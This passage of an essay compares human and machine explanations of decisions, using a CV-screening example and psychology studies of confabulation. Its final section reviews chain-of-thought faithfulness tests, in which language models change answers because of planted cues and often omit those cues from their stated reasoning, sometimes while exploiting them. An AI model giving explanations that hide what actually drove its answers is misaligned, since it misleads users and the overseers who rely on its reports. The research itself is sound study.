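| What carries it out | Wires and transistors | Computer chips | Nerve cells |

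Dennett's stances are ways for an observer to predict a system, whereas Marr's levels are parts of a full account of it. The top level includes a justification of why the task is the right one. That justification is very good for the register but weak for the hiring model, because the company wants good supervisors and the model only predicts past choices. An applicant could object to this without knowing anything about the model's weights.

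Marr also insisted that an explanation be sought at the level where the question arises. He thought it pointless to study transistors to understand a fast Fourier transform, a method of splitting a signal into its frequencies. If the company wants to know why a gap of twelve months counts so much more than a gap of eleven, it needs an account of the model's algorithm. That account wouldn't help explain the manager, who may weigh gaps differently. Two systems can both compute, and even do the same job, yet need different explanations at the level in question.

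### Gödel's theorem, the Chinese room and skill without rules

Critics of the computational theory have tried to show that minds can do something no computer can. One attempt relies on Kurt Gödel's 1931 proof that any consistent logical system powerful enough for arithmetic contains statements that cannot be proved or disproved within it. The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued from this in 1961 that the mind is not a machine, and the physicist Roger Penrose later did the same.

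For a machine that prints statements of arithmetic as it proves them, Gödel's method yields a statement, G, which in effect means that the machine will never print G. If the machine printed G, it would be printing a falsehood. So if the machine never prints falsehoods, it never prints G, and G is true. A mathematician can follow this reasoning and see that G is true, although the machine cannot prove it. Lucas and Penrose conclude that the mathematician is not that machine, and by the same reasoning is not any other machine.

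But the mathematician can know that G is true only if she knows that the machine never prints falsehoods. If she is a very complicated machine herself, she may be unable to know this about herself. Turing had already answered an earlier version of the objection. He wrote that nobody had proved that the human intellect is free of such limits, and that a person who outdoes one machine has not outdone all machines at once. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, there is wide agreement that the argument from Gödel fails. Even if it worked, it would concern mathematical ability, which the manager does not need in order to reject a CV.

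John Searle objected in 1980 that following a program cannot be enough for understanding. He imagined a man who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with a rule book in English. People outside pass him questions in Chinese. He looks up the shapes, copies out the characters that the book prescribes, and passes them back. The rule book is a program, and the man follows it perfectly. The people outside think he is fluent, but he understands none of the Chinese.

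A common reply to Searle's Chinese room argument is that the man is only one part of a system that understands Chinese as a whole. Searle answered that the man could memorize the rulebook and work outdoors, making him the whole system, and he still would not understand Chinese. Others deny that brains have an advantage over machines here, since no single nerve cell understands Chinese either. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Computational Theory of Mind* reports Dennett's view that nothing can operate on meanings directly, but that a machine operating on the form of symbols can approximate this quite well.

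If the Chinese room argument works, it shows that understanding takes more than computation, not that brains don't compute. The manager and the model would then both compute, but only the manager would know what his reasons meant. Suppose the man in the room followed a rule book for rejecting job applications. Inspectors could trace every rule he applied, so he would be far less opaque than the manager. But if an applicant asked in Chinese why he had rejected her, he would hand her an answer he could not read.

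In 1972, Hubert Dreyfus doubted that programs could capture intuitive skill. An experienced manager who sees at once that a CV is wrong for the job does not seem to consult a list of rules. Turing had discussed a similar argument and distinguished rules of conduct from laws of behaviour. "Stop at a red light" is a rule of conduct, which people can know and follow. No set of these rules covers every case, and a faulty signal might show red and green together. Laws of behaviour are the laws of nature that apply to a person's body, whether or not the person knows them. The manager can therefore lack rules of conduct for reading CVs even though laws of behaviour govern his brain.

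Turing added that failing to find such laws is poor evidence that there are none. He had written a small program for the computer at Manchester that took any sixteen-figure number and returned another. He defied anyone to learn enough from its outputs to predict what it would return for a new number.

Trained networks have weakened one part of Dreyfus's case. The company's model computes without a written rule about gaps. Networks have also done well at tasks that once seemed to need intuition, such as playing Go, although this does not show that people do them the same way. Another part of his case bears directly on explanation, because asking an expert which rule she followed invites a post hoc rationalisation if she did not consult one.

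### A calculator and a judge

None of these objections refutes the claim that the brain computes, but nobody has proved it either. Even if it is true, computing does not by itself create a duty to give reasons. A judge and a pocket calculator would both compute, but only the judge owes anyone reasons. Even she does not have to explain her lunch order, although her brain is computing when she makes it. Searle argued in 1990 that a wall implements every program, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules matches the program's steps. Most supporters of the computational theory reply that a real computer must also be set up to respond properly to other inputs. If Searle were right, though, we could infer even less about what something owes from the fact that it computes.

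Standards of explanation seem to depend on other things, including the decision-maker's role. A judge has authority over a prisoner, who has to serve the sentence. If a prison uses a calculator to work out the prisoner's release date, the official who relies on it has to explain the calculation.

Access to the decision-maker's workings also matters. The haulage company can store its model, rerun it on an altered CV and read every weight. It cannot do any of this with the manager's brain, and it is unreasonable to demand an explanation that nobody can obtain. Which explanation is worth having also depends on how the decision-maker can be corrected. Engineers who can retrain the model may need to know which part of it reacts to CV gaps. The manager's employer cannot adjust his nerve cells, but can tell him to stop penalising gaps and check whether he has.

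A defender of the argument could say that the calculator is an unfair example because step 3 was only about people and machines in the same role. This is reasonable, but the conclusion then depends on the shared role, and steps 1 and 2 add almost nothing. If neuroscientists found that the brain does not compute, judges would still owe prisoners the same explanations. The argument has a more modest use against the view that a machine cannot have reasons because it is merely mechanical. If human reasoning is also mechanical, being mechanical does not rule out having reasons.

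Human decisions would be no easier to explain if thinking were something other than computation. If the manager reached his verdict through a flash of insight that no program could reproduce, nobody could write down the steps that led to it, even in principle. He would still have only his own words to offer, and observers would have less to check them against. A soul would not make his verdict easier to explain either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the computational theory is neutral on whether physical matter or "soul-stuff" does the computing.

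### Chance in the brain

Computation can be deterministic, as in Turing's original machine, or stochastic, as in Putnam's automaton. It is therefore compatible with both of the contrasts people sometimes draw, between rule-bound machines and free human beings and between erratic machines and steady human judgement. Turing noted that observers cannot normally tell whether a machine has a random element, because a machine that takes its choices from the digits of π looks much like a random one.

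The brain appears to be stochastic. *Wrist Proprioception*, a study of how people sense the position of their wrists, cites Faisal and colleagues for the finding that noise pervades the nervous system, from the senses to the control of movement. "Noise" here means variation in the activity of nerve cells, not unwanted variation between decisions. One effect, described in *Neural structure of a sensory decoder for motor control*, is that movements differ from trial to trial even when the sensory input is identical. *Neuromotor Noise, Error Tolerance and Velocity-Dependent Costs in Skilled Performance* reports recordings from the brain's motor areas in which fluctuations during preparation for an arm reach accounted for half of the variability in its speed.

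Reaching for an object is very different from sentencing a defendant, but people's judgements also vary. *Endogenous precision of the number sense* reports that people's estimates of numbers varied more when the numbers came from a wider range. The researchers tested whether noise in how people responded could explain this on its own. A model that also included noise in the thinking itself beat the response-noise model by more than 1,100 points on a standard measure that penalises poor fit and complexity. A difference of 10 is usually considered very strong evidence.

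This variation may not be due to chance. *Neural variability, or lack thereof* recommends the term "unexplained variability", because researchers label activity as noise when it doesn't fit the function they assume the cells have. For example, cells that respond to sights may also take part in mental imagery, so an experimenter who doesn't know what a person is imagining will see variation they can't explain. Similarly, a manager who judges the same CV differently on two days may be reacting to something nobody recorded, such as the CV he read just before.

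Vul and colleagues give chance a more useful role in *One and Done?* (2014). They propose that people often decide by sampling, which means imagining one or a few possibilities and acting on those instead of weighing them all. Likelier possibilities come to mind more often. Suppose an applicant has a 70% chance of being suitable. A manager who knew this figure would always invite such applicants and be right 70% of the time. A manager who samples once imagines her doing well with probability 0.7 and badly with probability 0.3, so he is right in 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of cases. If he takes three samples and goes with the majority, he is right in about 61%.

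The extra samples may not be worth the time. If reading a CV takes a minute and each sample takes another, one sample allows 30 decisions an hour, of which about 17 are right. Three samples allow 15 decisions, of which about 9 are right. Deciding from one sample works well for many small choices but badly for a single grave one. It also resembles how a language model draws its next word. If the manager does choose like this, a faithful explanation of a rejection would have to mention luck, since he was mostly in favour of the applicant but a bad outcome happened to come to mind.

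### Why people go on asking for reasons

Neither determinism nor chance has stopped people from asking one another for reasons. *Freedom and Resentment* (Strawson, 1962) gives a good account of why, although it is about blame, not explanation. Some philosophers hold that if determinism is true, nobody deserves blame. Others answer that blame is still useful because it influences behaviour. Strawson thought this answer left out an important fact, that people care a great deal about the attitudes of others towards them.

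If someone treads on my hand by accident while trying to help me, it may hurt as much as if he did it out of contempt, but I will not resent it in the same way. Strawson called resentment, gratitude and similar responses reactive attitudes. He distinguished two kinds of plea that lead people to give up their resentment. Some, such as "he didn't know" or "someone pushed him", excuse a particular act. Others, such as "she is only a child" or "he was acting under hypnosis", exempt the person, at least for a while. Pointing out that a law of nature governed the act is neither kind of plea, because determinism does not imply that everyone is ignorant, pushed or hypnotised.

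The same holds for reasons. Strawson has one of his philosophers point out that the reasons people think they have are often their real reasons and not rationalisations, and that determinism would not make this false. If the manager says he turned the applicant down because of the gap, the fact that his nerve cells obey physical laws does not show that he is wrong. Chance can matter in a single case. If his hand jerked and he clicked "reject" by mistake, he has an excuse but no reason to give. But the general fact that brains are noisy does not make every decision an accident of this kind.

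Scholars disagree about how Strawson's defence works. McKenna and Russell quote his later view that our natural disposition to these attitudes protects them from arguments that they are unjustified. The Open University's *New light on compatibilist versus incompatibilist debate* presents him as arguing that the attitudes are part of the framework of any recognisably human life, so it is useless to question them as a whole. *Freedom, Resentment, and the Metaphysics of Morals* rejects the common reading that people are incapable of giving them up. McGeer (2014) also finds a consequentialist strand in his defence, in which the effects of the practice help to justify it. A sceptic can still object that the practice may be unfair even if it is natural and useful.

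### Whether machines could join the practice

The case for including machines in the practice of giving reasons can draw on the oral examination. Turing observed that examiners use follow-up questions to find out whether a student understands something or has learnt it parrot-fashion. His imaginary examiner asks the writer of a sonnet that mentions "a summer's day" whether a spring day would do as well or better, then suggests a winter's day, and gets sensible answers. Turing thought that if a machine kept this up, few people would go on calling it an easy contrivance. As well as answering fluently, though, the machine would have to give the reasons that actually produced its decisions, and change its later decisions when someone showed that a reason was bad. A supporter of Putnam would add that what the machine is made of is irrelevant. Adults already bring children into the practice gradually,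 as the children become able to answer for what they do.

The opposing argument is that reactive attitudes respond to regard or contempt, and it is doubtful that a hiring model has either. An applicant can be angry about the model's score, but it makes little sense for her to feel slighted by the model. People commonly treat a machine as something to test, adjust and retrain. Strawson described a similar "objective attitude" towards people who are exempt from blame, and the Open University notes that anyone who takes this attitude cannot have some kinds of interaction. On this view, a machine's answers can be useful evidence about a decision, but the machine is not accountable for it.

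On McGeer's reading, the matter depends partly on results. A manager who is challenged by an applicant may feel ashamed and read the next CV more carefully. Answering one applicant normally doesn't change a model's weights, so the next applicant faces the same model unless someone at the company acts on the complaint. Engineers could build a system that learns from challenges, and challenging it would then have some of the same effects. Those effects would not settle whether the system cared about the people it had wronged. The applicant might reasonably resent the company instead, since it chose the model, set the cut-off at 0.50 and could have asked a person to read her CV.

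## People explaining their own choices

The manager who told the applicant that the job called for someone who had led a team may have believed he was giving his real reason. If so, he misinformed her without either of them knowing. Zerilli and colleagues rely on experiments about such mistakes to argue that people are less transparent than they seem. The experiments are good evidence that people can be wrong about their own reasons, but much weaker evidence about how often they are.

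### Stockings, a teacher and a job applicant

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a study in which 52 passers-by judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was of the best quality. They preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one, but nobody mentioned position when asked for their reasons. When the interviewer asked directly whether position could have made a difference, almost everyone said no, usually with a worried look that suggested they thought he was mad.

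*Right-side Bias in Choosing an Item from Identical Objects* reports that researchers have often found people choosing from the middle rather than the right, for example when picking among pens, chairs or packets of chewing gum. Position still affects these choices, so Nisbett and Wilson's main point still holds.

In another of their experiments, people reversed cause and effect. Students watched an interview with a college teacher who had a European accent. Half saw him being warm and enthusiastic, and half saw him being rigid and distrustful. His looks, accent and mannerisms were essentially the same in both versions, but most students who saw the warm version found them attractive, while most who saw the cold version found them irritating. The students denied that their opinion of the man had affected these ratings. Those who saw the cold version said instead that his accent and mannerisms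 had made them dislike him.

The study closest to the haulage company's case is by Nisbett and Bellows, and Nisbett and Wilson report it in the same article. Women read a long file about someone applying for a job as a counsellor in a crisis centre. The researchers varied five factors: whether the file described the applicant as attractive, whether it gave her superb academic credentials, whether it said she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, whether it said she had been in a serious car accident, and whether the reader expected to meet her. The readers then judged the applicant and said how much each factor had influenced them. The researchers compared readers who had seen different files to work out how much influence each factor actually had. They also asked outsiders who had not read a file to guess how such factors would affect their own judgments.

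The table gives the correlations. A value of 1 means two sets of figures rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Judgement of the applicant | Readers' reports and actual influence | Readers' reports and outsiders' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy towards clients | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| How much the reader liked her | −0.31 | 0.89 |

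The readers were very accurate about what had shaped their view of her intelligence and very inaccurate about what had shaped their other judgements of her. The outsiders gave much the same answers as the readers in both cases. Nisbett and Wilson conclude that people explain their judgements by asking themselves what would plausibly lead someone to such a judgement, rather than by remembering how they reached it. Everyone knows that good grades make a person seem intelligent. On this view, another depot manager who had not seen the applicant's CV could have told her everything she learns from the manager's answer.

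Each of these correlations rests on average figures for only five factors, so the difference between 0.14 and −0.31 means little. Averages can also hide individuals' accurate knowledge of their own reactions. If the spilled coffee made some readers like the applicant more and annoyed others, all of them might report their own reaction correctly even though the average effect was near zero.

Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge that they picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions about what would influence people were no more accurate than the participants' reports. They also note that some of the shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly, and that an influence can tip a decision without being its main cause, so people who named something else were not always mistaken. Their claim is narrower than the article's reputation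 suggests. They expect people's reports to be right when the real cause is noticeable and plausible, and wrong otherwise.

That is little comfort to a rejected applicant. If the manager turned her down for a good and obvious reason, he will probably report it correctly. He is least likely to be able to explain his decision faithfully when the cause was odd or improper, such as the order of the CVs or her accent, which is when she most needs a faithful explanation.

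### The swapped photographs

The stockings study shows an influence on shoppers as a group. It cannot show that any particular shopper was wrong about their reasons, because some would have picked the pair on the right anyway. A team at Lund University found a way to detect such errors in individuals. In *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006) present this method as a continuation of work that many people had cited but nobody had turned into a research programme.

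In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome in a simple decision task* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face they found more attractive. Each person saw 15 pairs, and on three of them the experimenter used a card trick to swap the faces. He held up two photographs, each with a copy of the other face hidden behind it. When the participant pointed to one, he laid the photographs face down and slid over the hidden card, so the participant picked up the face they had rejected. He then asked them why they had chosen it.

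Participants noticed only 46 of 354 swaps (13%) at the time. Including swaps they said in later interviews they had noticed raised the share to at most 26%. Participants had two seconds, five seconds, or as long as they liked to look. Unlimited time helped a little, but even then, when the two faces looked quite different, people caught no more than 27% of the swaps on the spot. The researchers call this failure "choice blindness".

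Most people then gave reasons for a choice they had not made. Some answers cited a feature that only the wrong face had, as when someone who had picked a blonde woman said she had chosen the face for its dark hair. Such an answer cannot faithfully explain the original choice. Other answers fitted only the original face. For example, a participant holding a picture of a solemn woman might say she had liked the smile. Many answers were too general to assign to either face.

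Three raters compared answers given after a swap with answers about genuine choices, without knowing which were which. They found no difference in emotion, detail or confidence. According to The Psychologist, Johansson said that interviews afterwards had ruled out the possibility that participants noticed the swap but were too polite to mention it.

The applicant therefore cannot tell from the manager's tone whether he is explaining his decision or rationalising it, and the manager cannot tell either. This is the experiment's most useful result for comparing people with machines, because people often take a fluent, confident answer as a sign that the speaker knows.

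The experiment does not show that people's reasons for their real choices are false, because a person can invent a reason when someone has secretly changed the facts and still report correctly when nobody has. For the same reason, it does not establish what Johansson and colleagues call a radical reading, on which confabulation (sincerely making up a reason) is normal and anyone who believes a report is truthful has to argue for it. The choice in the experiment also had no consequences. A manager who had interviewed two job candidates for an hour each would presumably notice if the wrong one arrived for work.

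### When people's reports are accurate

In *Unconscious influences on decision making*, Newell and Shanks (2014) reject the sweeping conclusion that people lack insight into their decisions. They think many of the famous experiments tested insight badly. Drawing on earlier work, including Ericsson and Simon (1980), they set four conditions for a fair test. Embarrassment and similar pressures must not distort the answers. The questions must be about what actually drove the decision. The researcher must ask them during the decision or very soon after it, and must provide the same cues that were present when the person decided.

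Newell and Shanks argue that the stockings experiment fails the second condition. People usually look at a row of goods from left to right. Suppose a shopper compares each pair with the one before and prefers the new pair if it is no worse. If the stockings are identical, she ends up with the last pair, on the far right. She decided by comparing quality, so she is right to say so and to deny that she chose by position. Newell and Shanks compare her to someone who views flats from Monday to Thursday and takes the last one. Nobody would say that the day of the week had unconsciously influenced him.

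This is a better defence of the shopper's self-knowledge than of her explanation. Suppose the haulage company's manager reads four equally good CVs in the same way and invites the fourth applicant. He can truthfully say that she was at least as good as the others. But he would have invited the first applicant if the pile had been in reverse order, and she cannot learn this from his answer. If the company's model favoured whichever CV it processed last, an auditor would certainly report the processing order as a cause of the decisions. A fair comparison would also count the order of the pile against the manager, whatever he was thinking.

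Newell and Shanks also cite later experiments in which people predicted or explained their own responses better than observers could, contrary to what Nisbett and Wilson found. They then review research that is closer to professional work than the stocking experiment. Researchers give an expert a long series of cases and calculate from the decisions how much weight each feature carried. If a manager's invitations fall by 40 percentage points when a CV has a gap and by only 5 when it lacks team leadership, the gap carried more weight. The researchers then compare these weights with the ones the expert claims to use.

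Early studies found that people were poor at describing how they weighed different factors. In a 1972 study of 13 professional stockbrokers, the weights they said they used had a correlation of only 0.34 with the weights calculated from their judgments. People tended to overstate their use of minor factors and understate their reliance on major ones.

People gave better answers in later studies that questioned them differently. Harries and colleagues had general practitioners decide whether to prescribe drugs to 130 imaginary patients. Ten months later, they showed each doctor twelve bar charts of the weights that different doctors had used and asked for the three most like their own. Only 48% included the right chart, though this was well above the 25% expected from guessing. Lagnado and colleagues asked people to rate how much they had relied on each clue after every prediction in a learning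 task. These ratings agreed well with the calculated weights, and people could tell the strong clues from the weak ones.

Some of the apparent errors may also come from the method. A doctor who treats high blood pressure and excess weight as interchangeable warnings may use one for some patients and the other for the rest. She will call both very important, which is a fair description of what she does, but the calculation gives each a moderate weight.

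Stated weights still have limits. Reilly and Doherty found that calculated weights predicted people's further judgements better than their stated weights did in almost every case, so people had missed something about how they made their decisions. The result was less one-sided when Ikomi and Guion used a different method, structured interviews with 19 flight instructors about how they made judgements. For 12 of the instructors, the policy they described predicted their judgements better than the calculated weights did.

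How accurately people can explain their own choices therefore seems to depend heavily on the task and on how and when someone asks. An employer who wants accurate explanations from managers should ask about specific features of a CV while they are still looking at it. An applicant who asks three weeks later will probably get a worse answer. Nisbett and Wilson expected explanations to become more stereotyped as time passes and people forget what was in front of them.

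### How a stated reason can bind the next decision

Peters accepts that people often misreport why they decided, but he thinks the usual comparison with machines leaves out how giving a reason affects later behaviour. A person who gives a reason describes her mind but also takes on a commitment, and others will criticise her if she does not keep to it. Philosophers use the term mindshaping for the way people make themselves easier to predict by acting in line with their own descriptions of themselves. A reason that played no part in the first decision can therefore become a cause of later ones.

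Further choice-blindness experiments give this some support. When participants later chose again between the same two faces, they tended to pick the one they had given reasons for, although they had rejected it at first. In a similar 2018 study on politics, Strandberg and colleagues asked people to rate a policy statement, then falsely told some of them that their rating applied to the opposite statement. Many did not notice and defended a view they had not expressed. Their attitudes were still different a week later, especially if they had given reasons for the false rating.

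People can also mistakenly reject their own choices. In *The right face at the wrong place*, Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024) found that people confidently rejected an outcome they had wanted if they had reached it by the wrong movement, and that the rejection changed their later preferences. The evidence that supports Peters is also a little worrying, because these people became consistent by adopting preferences that an experimenter had planted.

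Suppose the manager tells the first applicant that he rejected her because the job needs someone who has led a team, when the real cause was the gap in her CV. The next applicant has led a team of eight for three years and also has an eighteen-month gap. If the manager treats his explanation as a commitment, he overcomes his unease about the gap and invites the second applicant. His explanation is then a good guide to the second decision, even though it was false of the first. It also helps the first applicant, who can now get experience leading a team and apply again with a real chance.

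A third applicant has no gap but has never led a team. Last week the manager would have invited her to an interview. Now he has to turn her down to be consistent with a reason he made up for someone else. The company gains if that reason is a good rule, but otherwise she has lost an interview because of a rationalisation. If Peters is right, the manager becomes more predictable, but his decisions could still be wrong.

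The manager may also abandon the commitment without noticing. When he considers the second applicant, he could decide that a team of eight is too small, or that leadership experience from three years ago is out of date. Each sounds like a refinement of the original reason, but the gap still influences his decision. A vague reason such as "not quite the right profile" does not commit him to anything.

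Peters argues that people must be fairly good at keeping to the reasons they give, because others seldom accuse them of inconsistency. But such accusations may be rare because others can't detect the inconsistency. A rejected applicant, for example, never sees the other CVs. Peters himself expects people to keep to their reasons most where colleagues check one another's decisions, as in medicine and the courts, and he accepts that weakness of will can prevent it. He claims only that human decisions are sometimes more transparent than those of AI systems.

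The company can check whether the manager is consistent. Suppose that over a year, 40 applicants have led a team, 30 without a long gap and 10 with one. If the manager invites 18 of the 30 but only 1 of the 10, team leadership cannot explain the difference. Other differences between the two groups might, but he should at least explain his decisions to the company. The company can run the same kind of check on its model, or on a language model that explains its own answers.

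The model's stated reason has no influence on its later decisions. If a tool such as LIME is wrong about one CV, it will be wrong in the same way about the next unless an engineer steps in. Peters thinks this arrangement makes sense, because if the simple explanation controlled the complicated model, the company might as well drop the model and use the simple rule. However, he compares only one person with one system. If a company's engineers retrained the model whenever its decisions departed from its stated reasons, the company as a whole would have something like the manager's commitment.

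Peters also warns that an automatic note that reads like a manager's letter can gain trust it doesn't deserve. People have learned to trust those who give reasons, because people who give reasons usually try to act in line with them. He would tell applicants that the note carries no such commitment, though he recognizes that this could make them distrust systems that are in fact very accurate.

Peters gives another reason to trust experts who cannot explain themselves. A doctor's quick intuition may have begun as slow reasoning that she learned in training, practised for years and then forgot, so it can have a sound basis even though she can no longer explain it. A model's patterns come from correlations in data, which nobody weighed as reasons. Peters admits that the argument depends on what the expert absorbed, because people absorb stereotypes in the same way. The depot manager's distrust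 of gaps could come from a sound lesson about supervisors or from a prejudice he picked up from his first boss, and he may no longer know which.

### Thinking one understands a judge

People also overestimate how well they understand other people's minds. Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner, in *The Human Black-Box* (2022), asked about 400 people online to rate, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely), how well they understood the way a judge or an algorithm estimates a defendant's risk of reoffending. Two more groups of the same size rated their understanding of hiring from video interviews and diagnosing disease from scans. Half of the participants gave their ratings straight away. The others first had to explain in detail how the person or the algorithm makes the decision, which tends to show people how little they know.

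| Decision-maker | Rated straight away | Rated after trying to explain |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | 5.35 | 3.22 |
| Algorithm for reoffending | 3.96 | 3.03 |
| Recruiter | 5.92 | 3.74 |
| Algorithm for video interviews | 4.15 | 2.94 |
| Radiologist | 4.69 | 2.94 |
| Algorithm for scans | 3.17 | 2.61 |

Trying to explain lowered all the ratings, but it lowered the ratings for people far more than those for algorithms. The judge's lead over the algorithm shrank from 1.39 points to 0.19, while the recruiter still led by 0.80.

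Bonezzi and colleagues suggest that people imagine how they would make the decision themselves and assume that a judge does the same. In a second experiment, they told some participants that ordinary people find it easy to assess a defendant's risk, and told others that it is very hard. Those who heard it was easy overestimated their understanding of the judge more. Their ratings of that understanding fell by 1.38 points after they tried to explain the judge's decision-making, compared with 0.48 for those who heard it was hard. The information made no reliable difference to how much participants overestimated their understanding of the algorithm. In a third experiment, listing their differences from a radiologist reduced people's overconfidence about understanding the radiologist, while listing their differences from an algorithm had no such effect.

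The method measures how well people feel they understand, but nobody tested their actual understanding. This matters for the dispute about standards. Falling ratings show that people had overestimated how well they understood judges, but not that a judge is as much of a black box as an algorithm, which Bonezzi and colleagues more or less assume from the start.

Imagining oneself in the other person's place can also work. In the crisis-centre study, outsiders who had read no file guessed almost perfectly what had influenced the readers' judgements of intelligence, because they judge intelligence in much the same way. They failed to guess what had influenced liking and sympathy, which people also get wrong about themselves. So an applicant may understand a manager's decision quite well when he has obvious grounds for it, but hardly at all when it depends on whether he liked her. Her own way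 of judging gives her no similar guide to a network that reacts to combinations of features no person would notice.

### Whether the public asks more of machines

Bonezzi and colleagues also report three experiments in which people demanded less transparency from human decision-makers than from algorithms. *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2021), a study of bail decisions, points the other way. It used short stories based on real defendants from Broward County, Florida. Each participant read eight stories, four with a human judge and four with an AI program, and rated statements about responsibility from −3 (strongly disagree) to 3 (strongly agree). One statement was that the judge or program should justify the decision.

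Participants assigned this kind of responsibility more strongly than any other in the study, to people and programs alike. Among the 194 people who read about decision-makers, Lima and colleagues found no significant difference between the responsibility assigned to humans and to AI. Another 200 read about advisers who only recommended a decision to a judge, and they assigned it slightly less strongly to the AI adviser than to the human one, by 0.17 points on the seven-point scale. Participants did distinguish between people and programs in other ways. For example, they thought the human judges had more authority and skill for the task.

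The results may conflict less than they appear to. Lima and colleagues asked whether the decision-maker should justify itself. A person can want a justification from both humans and machines and still want a more detailed account of how the machine works, as the House of Lords committee did. The participants in the bail study also rated people and programs side by side, which may have encouraged them to be even-handed. They were younger, better educated and more liberal than the American public. Failing to find a difference between two groups of ratings also does not prove that there is none.

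If people do demand more explanation from machines than from other people, the illusion of understanding is one likely cause. An applicant who thinks she already knows how managers choose has little reason to press one for details. Bonezzi and colleagues conclude that it may harm society to hold accurate but inscrutable algorithms to higher transparency standards than less accurate people whom we only think we understand. Young (2022) says that human experts' decisions can be as inscrutable as algorithmic ones, but identifies the assumption that the algorithms are more accurate as the weak point in this argument. She adds that people may trust a judge because a long and competitive career suggests that the judge's methods are sound, and that a proven record of good decisions could earn an algorithm the same trust.

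No survey can settle what the standard ought to be. The public might demand more from machines because of an illusion, and the demand might still be right for other reasons, such as Hill's fear of bizarre errors. Even if everyone demanded the same from both, they could be wrong. The illusion is also another reason to doubt Zerilli and colleagues' inference that what people accept from officials is enough for machines. Applicants may accept a manager's brief answer only because they wrongly think they know how he decides. The company could respond by requiring less explanation from its model, or by having its managers write down what they are looking for before they open the CVs.

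## Language models explaining their own answers

If the haulage company uses a language model, the rejected applicant gets reasons that read much like a manager's. Researchers can check more easily whether she can rely on the model's reasons than on a manager's, because they can put the same question to the same model twice.

A language model can explain an answer afterwards, when someone asks, or write out its working beforehand, in what is known as a chain of thought. The software feeds each new word back into the network, so a chain of thought can influence the answer, whereas a later explanation cannot. Developers train "reasoning models" to write long chains of thought, and these models now lead in mathematics, science and coding. A chain of thought can still omit the factors that determined the answer.

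### Planting a cue

The usual test of faithfulness plants a cause and checks whether the explanation mentions it. Richard Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, used these steps:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record the answer.
2. Ask again, with a cue that points to a particular wrong answer. The cue might be that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C.
3. Check whether the answer has changed to C. If it hasn't, leave the question out.
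4. If it has, check whether the chain of thought acknowledges the professor's influence.

The faithfulness rate is the share of changed answers whose explanations acknowledge the cue. If a cue changes 40 answers and 10 of their explanations acknowledge it, the rate is 25%. The total number of questions doesn't affect the rate, because when the cue doesn't change an answer, there is no influence to acknowledge.

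Some answers change by chance. Suppose a model gives a different answer to 5% of questions when asked them again. Out of 500 questions, 25 answers would change, and with four options about 8 of those would happen to match the cue's suggestion. If those 8 are among the 40, the cue changed only 32 answers, and the rate is 10/32, or 31%. Young reduced this problem by having the software always choose the most probable word. *CRoS* (2026) counts only questions that the model answered correctly without the cue, and uses open-ended questions because a model is unlikely to guess a particular wrong answer.

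### Rates for different models

Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. According to Young, they gave models worked examples in which the position of the right answer followed a pattern, or told them what a supposed expert thought. These cues swayed the models' answers, but the chains of thought did not mention them.

Chen and colleagues then tested two reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the cues that had changed its answers 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Unfaithful chains of thought tended to be longer than faithful ones, so length does not indicate that an explanation is faithful. Chen and colleagues also studied training that rewards a model only for its final answers. When this training led models to exploit cues more often, the models mentioned the cues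 less than 2% of the time.

Young extended the test to twelve models whose weights anyone can download. He used six kinds of cue and 498 questions, some from 57 academic subjects and the rest from graduate-level science. One kind of cue only reordered the options and rarely changed an answer. The other five changed 10,276 answers, and Young had the explanations for these graded in two ways. In one, the language model Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the chain of thought presented the answer as depending on the cue. In the other, a program searched the explanations for telltale words such as "professor", and three other language models voted on those that contained none. The table gives the rates for some of the models.

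| Model | Chen and colleagues | Young, Claude as judge | Young, keywords and vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 25% | not tested | not tested |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 39% | 74.8% | 94.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | not tested | 89.9% | 97.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | not tested | 84.9% | 94.7% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | not tested | 68.3% | 98.9% |
| QwQ-32B | not tested | 56.3% | 66.5% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | not tested | 39.7% | 37.1% |

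The three figures for DeepSeek-R1 show why no single figure should be quoted as a model's faithfulness. Young suggests that his cues were more explicit than those of Chen and colleagues, that his judge was more lenient, and that the company serving the model may have updated it in the meantime. The grading method matters just as much. Qwen3.5-27B ranks first of the twelve models by keywords and vote but seventh when Claude is the judge. A keyword search accepts any mention of the professor, even a remark that the professor's opinion is irrelevant.

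Acknowledgement also varied widely with the kind of cue. With Claude as judge, models acknowledged 79.4% of the influential cues presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answer key, 53.9% of those attributed to a professor, and 35.5% of those presented as the model's own answer in an earlier conversation. Young also cites a study of logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 reported 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. If someone at the haulage company added a note that the regional manager thinks the applicant is unsuitable, she would want to know whether it influenced the decision. But such a note is more like the professor's opinion than the stolen answer key, so the model may be less likely to acknowledge it.

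A model with a high acknowledgment rate can still leave many changes unacknowledged if cues often change its answers. On average, the cues changed 44.6% of Qwen3.5-27B's answers but only 22.4% of Seed-1.6-Flash's. If Qwen fails to acknowledge about 32% of these changes and Seed about 60%, each has an unacknowledged change in roughly 14 of every 100 questions with a cue. A company choosing between them should ask how often outside opinions change each model's answers, as well as how often the model acknowledges that influence.

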